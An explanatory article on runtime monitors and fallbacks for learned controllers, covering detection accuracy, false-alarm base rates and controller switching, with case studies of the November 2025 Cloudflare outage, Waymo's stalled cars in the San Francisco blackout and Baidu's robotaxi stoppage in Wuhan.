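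*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) predicts safety violations directly. Its monitor uses the agent's Q-values, its estimates of the total future reward for each available action. The monitor groups states with similar Q-values, which reduced 424,962 states to 1,659 in one task. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then estimates the probability of a violation from the groups visited so far in the run. The monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for this probability passes 50 per cent.

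The researchers tested it on 1,000 runs of each of three simulated tasks:

| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 99 of 99 | 11 (1%) | 104 steps |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 132 of 132 | 2 (0.2%) | 74 steps |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 (4.8%) | 3 steps |

Highway driving is the most similar of the three to a network, because other vehicles affect the outcome and the agent can observe only those nearby. SMARLA also performed worst there, with more false alarms than correct alarms.

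SMARLA learned from 215 to 279 unsafe runs per task, far more examples than anyone has of a regional blackout. It also ignores any group of states that did not occur in its training data. Zolfagharian and colleagues considered stopping the agent when such states appeared, but found that there were few of them and that the predictions were usually right without them. In a rare event, ignoring unfamiliar states would discard the clearest sign that something was wrong.

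The most systematic comparison is *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) by Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew. They tested 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained policies for each. They measured the probability that a detector gives a moment after a fault a higher anomaly score than the same moment in a clean run, so guessing would score 0.5. The best detector scored 0.958. It learns how the system normally responds to each action and measures how far the actual response departs from that.

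Comparing runs at the same moment matters because many anomaly scores drift upwards during an ordinary run. When the researchers labelled the later part of clean runs as faulty, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to find a fault. Studies that compare the start of a run with its end may therefore report drift as a detection.

### Why most alarms are false

In the SMARLA tests, between 6 and 13 per cent of runs ended in a violation. Severe conditions are much rarer than that in operation, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose that 1 decision window in 10,000 is truly unusual, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. In a million windows, it raises 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. The probability that a given alarm is correct is

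$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.0001}{0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0098,$$

or about 1 per cent. With five-minute windows, the operator would get roughly three false alarms a day and one real event every five weeks. Staff would probably soon stop responding.

In SMARLA's pole-balancing test, 99 of 110 alarms were correct. If only 1 run in 10,000 were unsafe, fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

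In *CrossCheck*, Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor they built to check whether the routing controller on a large cloud company's wide-area network has received accurate information. They considered even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate unacceptable, because the information is nearly always right. The monitor ran on the live network for four weeks without influencing it. It caught the one known incident and raised no false alarms.

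This result is encouraging, but one incident is weak evidence of the detection rate, since a monitor that caught only half of all incidents would have an even chance of catching it. If CrossCheck ran every five minutes, it made about 8,000 checks, and by the rule of three its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1 in 2,700. At that rate, if one window in 10,000 were bad, there would be nearly four false alarms for each correct one.

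False alarms do less harm when they trigger an automatic switch than when they wake an engineer. If the fallback performs 5 per cent worse than the learned policy and false alarms put it in charge 1 per cent of the time, average performance drops by 0.05 per cent. The loss is much larger if each switch lasts for the rest of the session. Rotman and colleagues used a video of 240 chunks. If each chunk had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, 91 per cent of sessions would switch to the fallback unnecessarily.

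### Several alarms in a row

Requiring three alarms in a row reduces this problem. If errors in successive windows are independent, the chance of three false alarms is 0.01<sup>3</sup>, or one in a million, while the chance of catching a lasting event in its first three windows is still 0.99<sup>3</sup>, or 97 per cent. If 1 in 10,000 three-window runs is truly unusual, about 99 per cent of these combined alarms are correct.

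Real errors tend to cluster, however. A harmless but unusual event, such as a popular football match, can last for many windows and trigger the detector in each one. If every false alarm has a 50 per cent chance of repeating in the next window, three in a row occur in 0.25 per cent of cases, and only about 4 per cent of combined alarms are correct. A tester therefore needs to measure how often false alarms follow one another in ordinary operation, as well as the error rate for single windows.

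The other drawback is delay. When Mittag and colleagues averaged the best detector's score over 20 steps instead of using single steps, its accuracy on medium-strength faults rose from 0.929 to 0.969, but its average delay grew from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Delays were much longer in *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), an earlier comparison in which the same researchers tested eight detectors against nine faults in a simulated lunar lander. The detector that best distinguished faulty moments from clean ones took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, out of a possible 334. Its designers had set the threshold at the highest score in clean data to avoid false alarms. The fastest detector took 49 steps.

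Whether such delays matter depends on how often the controller makes a decision and how fast the trouble spreads:

| System | Time between decisions | Three alarms in a row | Speed of the trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video player | 4 seconds | 12 seconds | A 10-second buffer is empty after 10 seconds without data |
| Wide-area routing | About 5 minutes | 15 minutes | A surge can overload a link within the first interval |
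| Grid control in Grid2Op | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | The collapse in Spain took 24 seconds |

The figure for the video player is optimistic, because the player measures throughput only after a chunk arrives. If the link drops to 0.5 Mbps while the policy keeps requesting the sharpest version, each chunk takes 34 seconds to arrive. Three alarms then take at least 103 seconds, and the video is frozen for most of that time.

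Making decisions more often shortens the wait but leaves less time for each check. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) states the constraint as

$$T_{\text{decision}} + T_{\text{assurance}} + T_{\text{enforcement}} \le T_{\text{control}},$$

where the terms are the times needed to choose an action, check it and carry it out, and the total time available. A fast loop may allow only a few simple checks. The three signals that Rotman and colleagues tested take between 0.5 and 4 milliseconds, which is negligible for a video player but a large share of the 10 milliseconds that Sage has for each decision.

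The warning also has to come early enough for the fallback to work. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes a monitor for walking robots that gave an average of 0.58 seconds' warning before a fall under the hardest pushes. That may be enough time for a robot to brace itself, but an operator who has to reconnect equipment by hand, as in Spain, needs minutes.

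### What these monitors miss

A policy can respond wrongly to inputs that look ordinary. The novelty detector for Pensieve received only throughput, so it would raise no alarm if a familiar link carried a video with unusually large chunks. Delayed measurements also look normal, because each one was correct a few steps earlier, but the controller is reacting to a state that has passed. No detector in the lunar-lander tests scored above 0.70 on this fault, and the best of the 15 later detectors scored only about 0.68 on two tasks. Networks are especially prone to these delays because measurements often travel over the same links that become congested.

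Copies of a policy can also make the same error, as Aurora agents trained in one simulator might. Five copies of Pensieve trained without near-outages could all choose the wrong version of a video on a nearly dead link, and because they agreed, the monitor would raise no alarm. A better check compares a prediction with what happens next, which measuring disagreement alone does not do. In the tests of 15 detectors, a single model that made this comparison scored 0.911 and raised an alarm after 12 steps on average, while disagreement among several models scored 0.864 and took 27 steps.

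Faults in the sensors or in the software that processes their readings affect both the controller and any monitor that uses the same data. Krentsel and colleagues examined five years of major outages on the cloud network and found that incorrect inputs to the controller had caused more than a third of them. In one case, a program assembled a map of the network without waiting for every router to reply, and the map lacked about a third of the available capacity. The routing software chose the best paths for that map, and those paths caused congestion on the real network. Existing checks accepted the map because no region was completely empty.

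CrossCheck compares measurements that should agree, so it does not rely on a single source. The bytes leaving one end of a link should match those arriving at the other, and the reported demand between two sites should match the traffic on every link along the path. A broken counter produces a mismatch in one place, while a wrong demand table produces mismatches across whole paths. In simulation, the system raised no false alarms even when 30 per cent of the router readings were missing or corrupted.

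Finally, a monitor that watches one controller cannot detect harm that many controllers cause together. O'Reilly's *Chapter 9. Resilience* describes storage servers that all requested their membership data from the same service after a network fault. Their retries overloaded the service, much as in the AWS outage, and the whole cluster went down within minutes. Each server was following a sensible rule for a lost connection. To detect the problem, an alarm would have needed to track total requests to the shared service.

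### Handing over in the middle of an event

The same problem can arise when monitors work correctly and many controllers switch to their fallback at once. Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* describes an outage of around 2001. The company's web servers looked up delivery times in a cache, a local store of recent answers, and queried the main database if the cache failed. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every server turned to the database, and the database locked up. This took down the whole website and Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would have lost access only to delivery times.

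Switching back and forth can do harm even with one controller. Suppose that a system has two errors, *x* and *y*, and that each controller changes them in one step as follows:

$$\text{learned: } (x, y) \to (2y,\ 0), \qquad \text{fallback: } (x, y) \to (0,\ 2x).$$

Starting from (1, 1), the learned controller removes both errors in two steps, producing (2, 0) and then (0, 0). The fallback also takes two steps, producing (0, 2) and then (0, 0). But if the monitor alternates between them, each controller doubles the error left by the other, and the errors become (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0), (0, 16) and so on.

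Holding each controller for at least two steps solves the problem in this example. Engineers call this minimum holding time a dwell time. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses one to make sure that the system has settled before the high-performance controller returns. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) sets a dwell time of 8 seconds for AI agents that manage a mobile network, because an action takes about 7 seconds to go round the control loop. A shorter dwell time would let the monitor switch again before the effect of the last switch was visible.

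Designers can also set a stricter condition for returning to the high-performance controller than for leaving it. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), *V* measures how far the system is from its safe operating point, and *c* marks the edge of the region from which the safe controller can recover. The high-performance controller returns only when *V* ≤ α*c*, with α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, *V* must fall to half of *c* before the switch back, so small fluctuations near the edge don't cause repeated switching.

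The handover also has to happen while the fallback can still succeed. The buffer rule can't prevent a stall once the buffer is empty. Some monitors therefore calculate which states the system could soon reach, and switch to the fallback before the system can enter a state where the fallback wouldn't work. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes such a design for a learned controller. The design depends on an accurate model of the system, which is hard to get for a network in an unfamiliar state.

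A less drastic option is to correct individual actions and otherwise keep using the learned policy, as ReGuard's correction rules and the safety shields for power grids do. *SafeLink-Agent* (2026) applies this idea to learned video players on Starlink satellite links, using a checker that changes only requests that break a safety rule. With Pensieve, the checker reduced the share of sessions with severe stalling and improved overall quality. With SABR, another learned player, replacing a simpler version of the checker with a stricter one cut the share of such sessions from 12.3 to 11.0 per cent but lowered the overall quality score by about 1 per cent.

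Amazon now almost never uses fallbacks that run only in emergencies, because an untested fallback is likely to contain unnoticed faults. Where a second method is essential, the company runs it continuously alongside the first and may pick between their answers at random. An operator of learned controllers could do the same by giving the hand-written rule a small random share of ordinary traffic every day, which would also let it compare the two continuously. But a small share would not have revealed the danger in Amazon's outage, since the database could easily serve a few servers without caches. The operator has to switch a whole region to the fallback at once to find that kind of fault, preferably at a quiet hour and with a way to stop the test.

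## The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

A learned model depends on ordinary software that supplies its data and acts on its output, and a fault in that software can do far more harm than a bad decision by the model. Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, blocking attacks and serving stored copies of pages. On 18 November 2025 the network failed to deliver much of its traffic for about three hours, after a file that supplied one of Cloudflare's machine-learning models grew too large. Axios (2025) listed Canva, Politico and its own site among those affected, and the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes also recorded failures at X, OpenAI and Anthropic (*Cloudflare Outage Analysis*, 2025). Cloudflare's chief executive called it the company's worst outage since 2019 in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025).

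### A score for every request

The model is part of Bot Management, a product that estimates whether a request comes from a person or an automated program. According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, a score of 1 means the request is almost certainly automated, 99 means it almost certainly comes from a person, and 0 means Bot Management did not evaluate it. Customers write their own rules for using the scores, such as blocking every request that scores below 30.

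The model's inputs, called features, each describe one trait of a request. A feature file lists the features in use. Every five minutes, a database query builds a new copy of this file, and Cloudflare's software sends it to every machine on the network.

### From a permission to a crash

The database spreads each large table over many servers. Users normally query a combined version of the table, in a section named "default", while underlying tables in a section named "r0" hold the data. Until that morning, a user who requested a list of a table's columns saw only those in "default". At 11:05 UTC, engineers deployed a change that also let users see the columns in "r0". They wanted the database to apply limits to each user separately, so that one person's bad query couldn't slow down everyone else's.

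The query that built the feature file requested every column of a table with a certain name without specifying the section, so it returned duplicates on servers with the new permissions. The file normally held about 60 features, but the bad version held more than 200. Prince describes this as a doubling, which would give only about 120 features, and the account doesn't explain the rest of the growth.

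The proxy, the program that handles each request, reserved memory for at most 200 features. It checked this limit, but the next instruction was written as though the check would always succeed. When the check returned an error, that instruction, a shortcut in the programming language Rust, stopped the program. The permission change and the memory limit were both sensible precautions, and 200 had seemed to leave plenty of room.

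The failure was in the model's data supply, as in many of the outages that Krentsel and colleagues examined. The model's learned behaviour was not at fault, so a search for traffic that it scores badly, or a proof about its outputs, would not have found the problem. The outage is also no evidence about how well the model copes with unusual traffic.

The limit may have prevented a less visible failure. If the proxy had reserved memory for 500 features, it might have loaded the duplicates and passed them to the model, which could have produced wrong scores without any crash. Raising the limit would therefore have been a poor fix on its own.

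### Error pages and false zeros

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy to a new one at the time, and the same file made the two proxies fail differently.

| | New proxy | Old proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the file | Stopped with an error | Kept running, but gave every request a score of 0 |
| Effect on visitors | Error page | Blocked if the site had a rule against low scores, otherwise none |
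| Effect on Cloudflare's count of server errors | Sharp rise | Probably none |

A score of zero was supposed to mean "not evaluated", but it is also below 30, so any rule that blocked scores below 30 blocked all visitors, including real people. A rule that blocked only scores from 1 to 29 would have let everyone through, including bots. Customers probably had little reason to think about this difference when they wrote their rules.

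The new proxy's failure was much easier to detect than the old proxy's. Bot Management normally blocks some visitors, and in ThousandEyes' measurements from before the outage, the expected response was a refusal with a test for the visitor to complete. A count of refusals does not distinguish wrongly blocked people from correctly blocked bots. To detect the old proxy's failure, Cloudflare would have had to notice that refusals had risen or that the scores had changed. Prince gives no estimate of how many people the old proxy's customers turned away.

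At 13:05 engineers switched two internal services, a data store called Workers KV and a login service called Access, to the old proxy, and errors fell. Presumably neither service needed a bot score, so the old proxy's false scores of zero did them little harm.

### Three minutes to detect, two hours to diagnose

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers deploy the permission change |
| 11:20 or 11:28 | Errors begin |
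| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:32 | Engineers start to investigate |
| 11:35 | They open an incident call |
| 11:48 | Cloudflare acknowledges the problem publicly |
| 13:05 | Workers KV and Access switch to the old proxy |
| 13:37 | Engineers, now confident that the feature file is the trigger, focus on restoring an earlier version |
| 14:24 | They stop the creation and release of new files |
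| 14:30 | A good file reaches the whole network and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

Prince's main text puts the first significant failures at 11:20, but the timeline at the end puts the first errors on customer traffic at 11:28. The automated test therefore took either 11 minutes or three to detect the failure. ThousandEyes' outside measurements show errors from about 11:30, which fits the later time better. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan for preventing further outages, says the failure lasted about two hours and ten minutes, but the main recovery came just over three hours after either start time.

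Whichever times are right, diagnosis took up most of the outage. The network kept recovering and then failing again, which is unusual for an internal error. Engineers were updating the database servers gradually, so the query produced a good file on an old server and a bad one on an updated server. ThousandEyes, measuring from outside, sometimes saw the same test of the same service succeed, fail a few minutes later and then succeed again. It attributes the pattern to proxies loading files at different times, whereas Prince describes the whole system recovering and failing as good and bad files replaced each other. Prince's explanation is more credible because Cloudflare could examine the files.

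Cloudflare updated the database gradually, which made the problem harder to diagnose and did not contain it. If, say, 10 per cent of the database servers had the new permissions, each new file had a 10 per cent chance of being bad, and a bad file went to everyone. In an ordinary gradual release at the same stage, 10 per cent of the traffic would be at risk, and engineers could compare it with the other 90 per cent. The expected harm is the same in both cases, but here there was no unaffected group for comparison. Once every database server had the change, every file was bad and the failures became continuous.

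Engineers first suspected an attack because a network of hijacked devices called Aisuru had frequently launched large ones, and because Cloudflare's public status page, which ran on another company's equipment, went down at the same time. The status page failure turned out to be a coincidence. During the outage, a spokesperson told Computer Weekly that Cloudflare had seen a spike in unusual traffic from 11:20 and didn't know the cause. A statement at 15:30 identified the configuration file as the cause. Engineers had started by investigating Workers KV, where the first symptoms appeared, and tried redirecting traffic and limiting accounts before they traced the errors further back.

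Some customers changed their internet addresses so that visitors bypassed Cloudflare. ThousandEyes recorded the first of these changes at 11:48, when Cloudflare acknowledged the problem. X did so at about 13:40 and became reachable again, but the network delay measured from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds. Customers who bypassed Cloudflare also gave up its protection against bots.

Many others couldn't log in to Cloudflare's dashboard to change their settings because the login page used Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that had also failed. After the main repair, the backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded the dashboard from 14:40 until engineers added capacity at about 15:30. A similar but much larger overload had prolonged the AWS outage a month earlier.

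### Which tests would have caught it?

The simplest test would have been a program that compared each new file with the previous one and rejected any file that contained duplicates or had tripled in length.

Loading a file with 201 features in staging, a copy of the system without real customers, would also have exposed the problem. The new proxy would have crashed immediately, but the old one would have passed unless the test also sent ordinary requests and checked that their scores were sensible. Testing only the database change would have been less useful, since the database was returning exactly what the new permissions allowed. The staging system would have needed the query that built the file and a proxy that loaded it.

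These tests are easy to identify in hindsight, but before the outage a tester would have had to distrust a file that Cloudflare's own software had produced every five minutes without trouble. Prince promised to check such files as strictly as data from users, which seems right. Testers can then automatically generate long, empty, truncated and duplicated files without guessing which fault will occur.

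Gradual release needs even less foresight. Cloudflare already released software gradually, first to its employees' traffic and then to growing shares of its customers, and reversed a release automatically if something went wrong. It also released new versions of the bot model in stages. *Monitoring machine learning models for bot detection* (Means, 2024) describes how engineers once noticed that scores were getting worse on home internet connections, where most visitors are human. The errors were spreading with a software release from smaller data centres to larger ones, and the engineers reversed the release before it reached most of them. Configuration files, including the list of the bot model's inputs, had no such stages and reached the whole network in seconds.

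A check on the distribution of scores would have detected the old proxy's silent failure. Suppose 1 per cent of requests normally score 0, and an alarm goes off when more than half of a random sample of 1,000 do. Chance alone would almost never set it off, so it would largely avoid the base-rate problem that makes most alarms for rare events false. Means reported that Cloudflare was already tracking score distributions but had not yet added the automatic alerts it planned. Prince's timeline from the following year mentions no such alert.

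### Was the speed necessary?

Cloudflare released the file so fast because bot operators change their methods quickly, and Prince calls frequent and rapid updates critical. A month later, Cloudflare wrote that near-instant release is useful in many cases but rarely necessary.

Cloudflare could release a new file every five minutes without sending it to the whole network at once. If each file passed through four stages that started five minutes apart, it would reach the last stage after 15 minutes. Most of the network would then detect bots with a list that was 15 minutes older, which would weaken detection during a fast-moving attack, but probably only slightly. Cloudflare estimated that a proxy that rejected the bad file and used safe default values would at worst have lost some recent fine-tuning of its bot detection.

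### Repairs, and two more outages

Cloudflare had another outage before it finished the repairs. On 5 December 2025, according to Cloudflare (2025), engineers used the same kind of instant global change to switch off an internal testing tool. The old proxy then tried to read a value that didn't exist, and sites that accounted for 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes. The new proxy, which had crashed in November, was unaffected, so neither version was reliably safer.

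The plan that followed called for gradual release of configuration changes, safer behaviour when a component fails, and emergency access that works even when Cloudflare's own products don't. This work carried risks too. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a change that accidentally withdrew some customers' routes to the internet. The change was meant to replace a manual procedure with a safer automated one, and *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2026) points out that it was part of the programme to prevent outages.

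In May 2026, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced that the programme was complete. A system called Snapstone now releases configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and reverses any that cause problems. If a proxy can't read a new file, it keeps the last good one, and if it has none, Bot Management lets traffic through. Cloudflare also banned the Rust shortcut outside tests and build scripts, and uses AI code reviewers to enforce the ban. It created backup ways to log in to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised the emergency procedures in April.

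Cloudflare expects that the November file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. This is plausible because the proxy would reject the file and the file would be released gradually, and either safeguard would limit the damage if the other failed. But the company does not report testing this by deliberately releasing an oversized file.

Keeping the last good file also makes failures harder to notice. If every new file were unreadable, websites would stay up while bot detection went out of date, and customers might not notice for days. Engineers therefore need an alarm for the age of the file in use, as well as for errors. For a site under attack, letting traffic through without a score can be worse than blocking it, and Cloudflare has said that some services will probably let customers choose whether to block or admit visitors when a check fails.

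The model now changes more often. In August 2026, Pope announced in *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence* that Cloudflare was retraining it continuously on live traffic. Each new version first runs in shadow mode, where it scores real requests without affecting visitors while engineers compare its results with the current version's. A version that scored everyone 0 would be obvious at this stage. A crash might still affect visitors, because a proxy that stops while loading a trial version also stops handling real requests.

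## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Some learned controllers send a request for human help when they are uncertain, which works only while someone is free to answer. Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco work this way. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune. Traffic lights went dark, Waymo's cars sent requests faster than its staff could answer them, and some cars stopped in the middle of intersections.

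### Asking before crossing

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross, and it waits in place for the answer. The car's uncertainty serves as a runtime monitor, and the remote worker is the fallback. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the week of the blackout, that it introduced these checks early in its deployment out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

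Waymo (2026) gave figures for the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its passenger service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the Commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. The cars made almost two such stops each on average, and the stops lasted at least 53 hours in total. More than 96 per cent of them ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest somebody had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals. It also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which confuses stops with cars.

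According to Waymo's blog post, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have made more than three-quarters of the crossings without one. A tester who scored each crossing separately might therefore have found the results fairly satisfactory.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals fail |
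| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning some cars because its own depots have lost power; city dispatchers start calling its hotline |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation begin to far exceed their usual volume |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
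| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

### How the queue grew

A request for help delays a single car by perhaps half a minute and may prevent a crash at an intersection where nobody is sure whose turn it is. The blackout caused trouble because so many cars had the same reason to request help.

Waymo has not published its request rates, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help about once an hour, at times that have nothing to do with one another. Staff then receive about 13 requests a minute. If they can clear 40, chance alone would push the number above 40 in a single minute about once in 2,000 years. Now a blackout gives every car a reason to ask once every 13 minutes. Staff receive 60 requests a minute, and if the requests keep coming at that rate, the backlog after 55 minutes is

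$$(60 - 40) \times 55 = 1{,}100.$$

A car that joins the queue at that point waits 27 minutes for an answer. The calculation assumes a fleet so large that requests keep arriving at the same rate, even though waiting cars don't send new ones. With only 800 cars, the backlog levels off at about 267, when the 533 cars still moving send 40 requests a minute. A third of the fleet is then standing still, and each car waits almost seven minutes for an answer.

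In both versions, the same staff would keep up with hardly any delay at 35 requests a minute but fall behind at 45. This sharp threshold may explain why the checks caused no trouble in smaller outages and why, by Waymo's account, the first hours of this one went well.

Waiting cars also cause further delays. They block other traffic, and Waymo lists congestion among the causes of its stops. They can also block one another. A car that gets an answer from staff can't move if the Waymo car in front of it is still waiting for one, so answering requests in the order they arrive can be a poor way to clear a street.

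### The city's records

San Francisco's transport agency filed the city's evidence two weeks after Waymo filed its own. The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency calls rose by only about 40 per cent that day, so the sevenfold increase must mostly reflect what the cars were doing rather than people's tendency to report more of everything during a blackout.

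Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes. They spent most of that time on hold, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Waymo later told the city's supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed the hotline. The city therefore lost its means of reporting blocked streets at about the time it most needed one. Dispatchers had already had trouble with the hotline during an emergency in June 2025, when they spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response.

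The ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers first called Waymo at 5:28 about the car blocking the ambulance, and at 5:55 they were still asking when help would come. The patient's outcome is not in the filing. Near Grant Avenue, a Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, although the city had messaged the company twice to keep its cars out of the area. Seven of the 42 reports are about stopped Waymo cars blocking public transport, in one case for 41 minutes.

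Waymo argues in its filing that the 1,593 stops do not measure its effect on traffic, because they include stops away from dark signals, such as those caused by erratic drivers, congested merges or a stationary vehicle ahead. It adds that some of the cars might have managed without the help they received. These are fair points about the total, but they do little to explain what happened with the ambulance or the hotline.

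The two accounts conflict most clearly in three places:

| | Waymo | City |
|---|---|---|
| The first hours | No notable problems at dark signals | A car in the way of firefighters at 2:20 pm, and hotline calls from about 3 pm |
| Cars that emergency crews moved | Two that it knows of | At least four |
| After 5:55 pm | Service suspended, cars parked or recalled | Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm |

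Some of these differences may come from what each side could observe. A firefighter who pushes a car aside during an emergency may not tell Waymo, and the car at the substation may have stopped for a reason other than a dark signal. SFMTA also acknowledges that it can't tell from its records which harm the cars caused and which the blackout caused. Waymo has the times and places of all 1,593 stops, which would settle most of the questions, but it treats them as confidential. At a conference with regulators in January, it declined to give even the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. It released the totals three weeks later.

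### Management on the night, or planning beforehand?

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't deal with so many cars needing help at once, and said the company should have suspended service as soon as the problems began.

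The illustrative queue supports his point about timing. With 800 cars, about 140 are waiting after ten minutes and 260 after 55, so suspending service early leaves far fewer cars to rescue. But a suspension only stops new rides. The cars are still on the street, and those Waymo recalls may have to cross more dark intersections on the way to a depot. This probably helps explain why the city received most of its reports after the suspension.

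Bryant Walker Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* puts more weight on planning. He and Matthew Wansley had already called for emergency plans that involve local officials and cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and retrieval crews, and roads blocked by the cars themselves. Smith has seen companies across the industry manage requests badly when there are more than their staff can handle. He also noticed pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and suggests that a company that treats each car as independent would find such jams hard to undo.

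Smith also questions the cars' design. A car with level 4 driving automation is supposed to reach a reasonably safe state without human help. He argues that level 3 may be the more accurate label for a car that pauses in a lane of moving traffic, where a human driver would not, while it waits for an answer. On this view, more staff would only partly solve the problem, because a car that can't get an answer should at least be able to pull over.

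### Why more miles would not have helped

By the time of the blackout, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver. Those miles are good evidence of how one car handles a street, even when a traffic signal is out. But because staff had time to answer nearly all the cars' requests for help, the miles provide very little evidence of how 800 cars and their remote staff handle a widespread blackout.

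A small trial can't produce the failure. If ten test cars stop at dark signals at the same moment, a staff large enough to clear 40 requests a minute can take all ten at once, and every car gets an answer in about half a minute. Running the trial for years, with a blackout every day, wouldn't change the result. The failure depends on the ratio of simultaneous requests to staff, and that ratio changes each time the company adds cars. Waymo comes close to saying this in its blog post when it describes refining its early checks to match its current scale.

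A test of the fleet should cover the cars, the staff, the hotline and the retrieval crews together. A company could switch off every signal in a simulated district, run as many simulated cars as it has on the road, and limit the answers to their requests to what its real staff can give. The simulation would have to let stopped cars block each other, or it would miss part of the jam. The company could also send its real staff a surge of recorded requests at a quiet hour and measure how long they take to answer. SFMTA asked regulators to require something like this, with emergency plans that grow with the fleet and are tested in tabletop exercises and, where a city requests it, on the road. In its answer to the Commission about the blackout, Waymo describes a round-the-clock incident team but no test of this kind.

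### Waymo's repairs

Waymo told the Commission that it had made two changes. It added an internal alert that warns of a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. The alert counts requests across the fleet, so it can detect a problem that no single car's monitor could. Staff can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.

Marking the region is the more important change because it addresses the cause of the queue. In the illustrative case, cutting requests by a little over a third would bring them below what staff can clear. However, cars will cross more dark intersections without a human check, when other drivers are less predictable than usual. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often staff used to tell a car not to go. If they almost always said yes, the check added little except delay, but neither the filing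 nor the blog post gives that figure.

Both repairs are also specific to dark signals. After a fireworks display in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge in heavy traffic and blocked streets, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, an entry in an online register of incidents, says that tow trucks had to remove some of them. Many cars again failed at the same time for the same reason, and a map of blacked-out regions would not have helped.

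Waymo seems to have acted earlier in a flood on 18 November 2026 than it did in the blackout. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, the company tracked the storm in advance, put fewer cars on the road and paused the service at around 11 am. Two cars still got stuck. This response is closer to what Koopman recommended, although a storm gives warning, unlike a substation fire.

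### Wuhan, where the cars stopped together

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm (Caixin, *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026). The police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). Some cars stopped on elevated roads and trapped passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, 2026).

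*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Phoenix news site (凤凰网), attributes the failure to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud computers. Each car then followed its rule for minimizing risk, which was to stop where it was, and several human drivers ran into vehicles ahead of them. Smith had asked what would happen in San Francisco if the blackout had also cut off wireless communication. The explanation for the Wuhan failure remains unconfirmed, because Baidu had not published the cause by September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the service had partly resumed.

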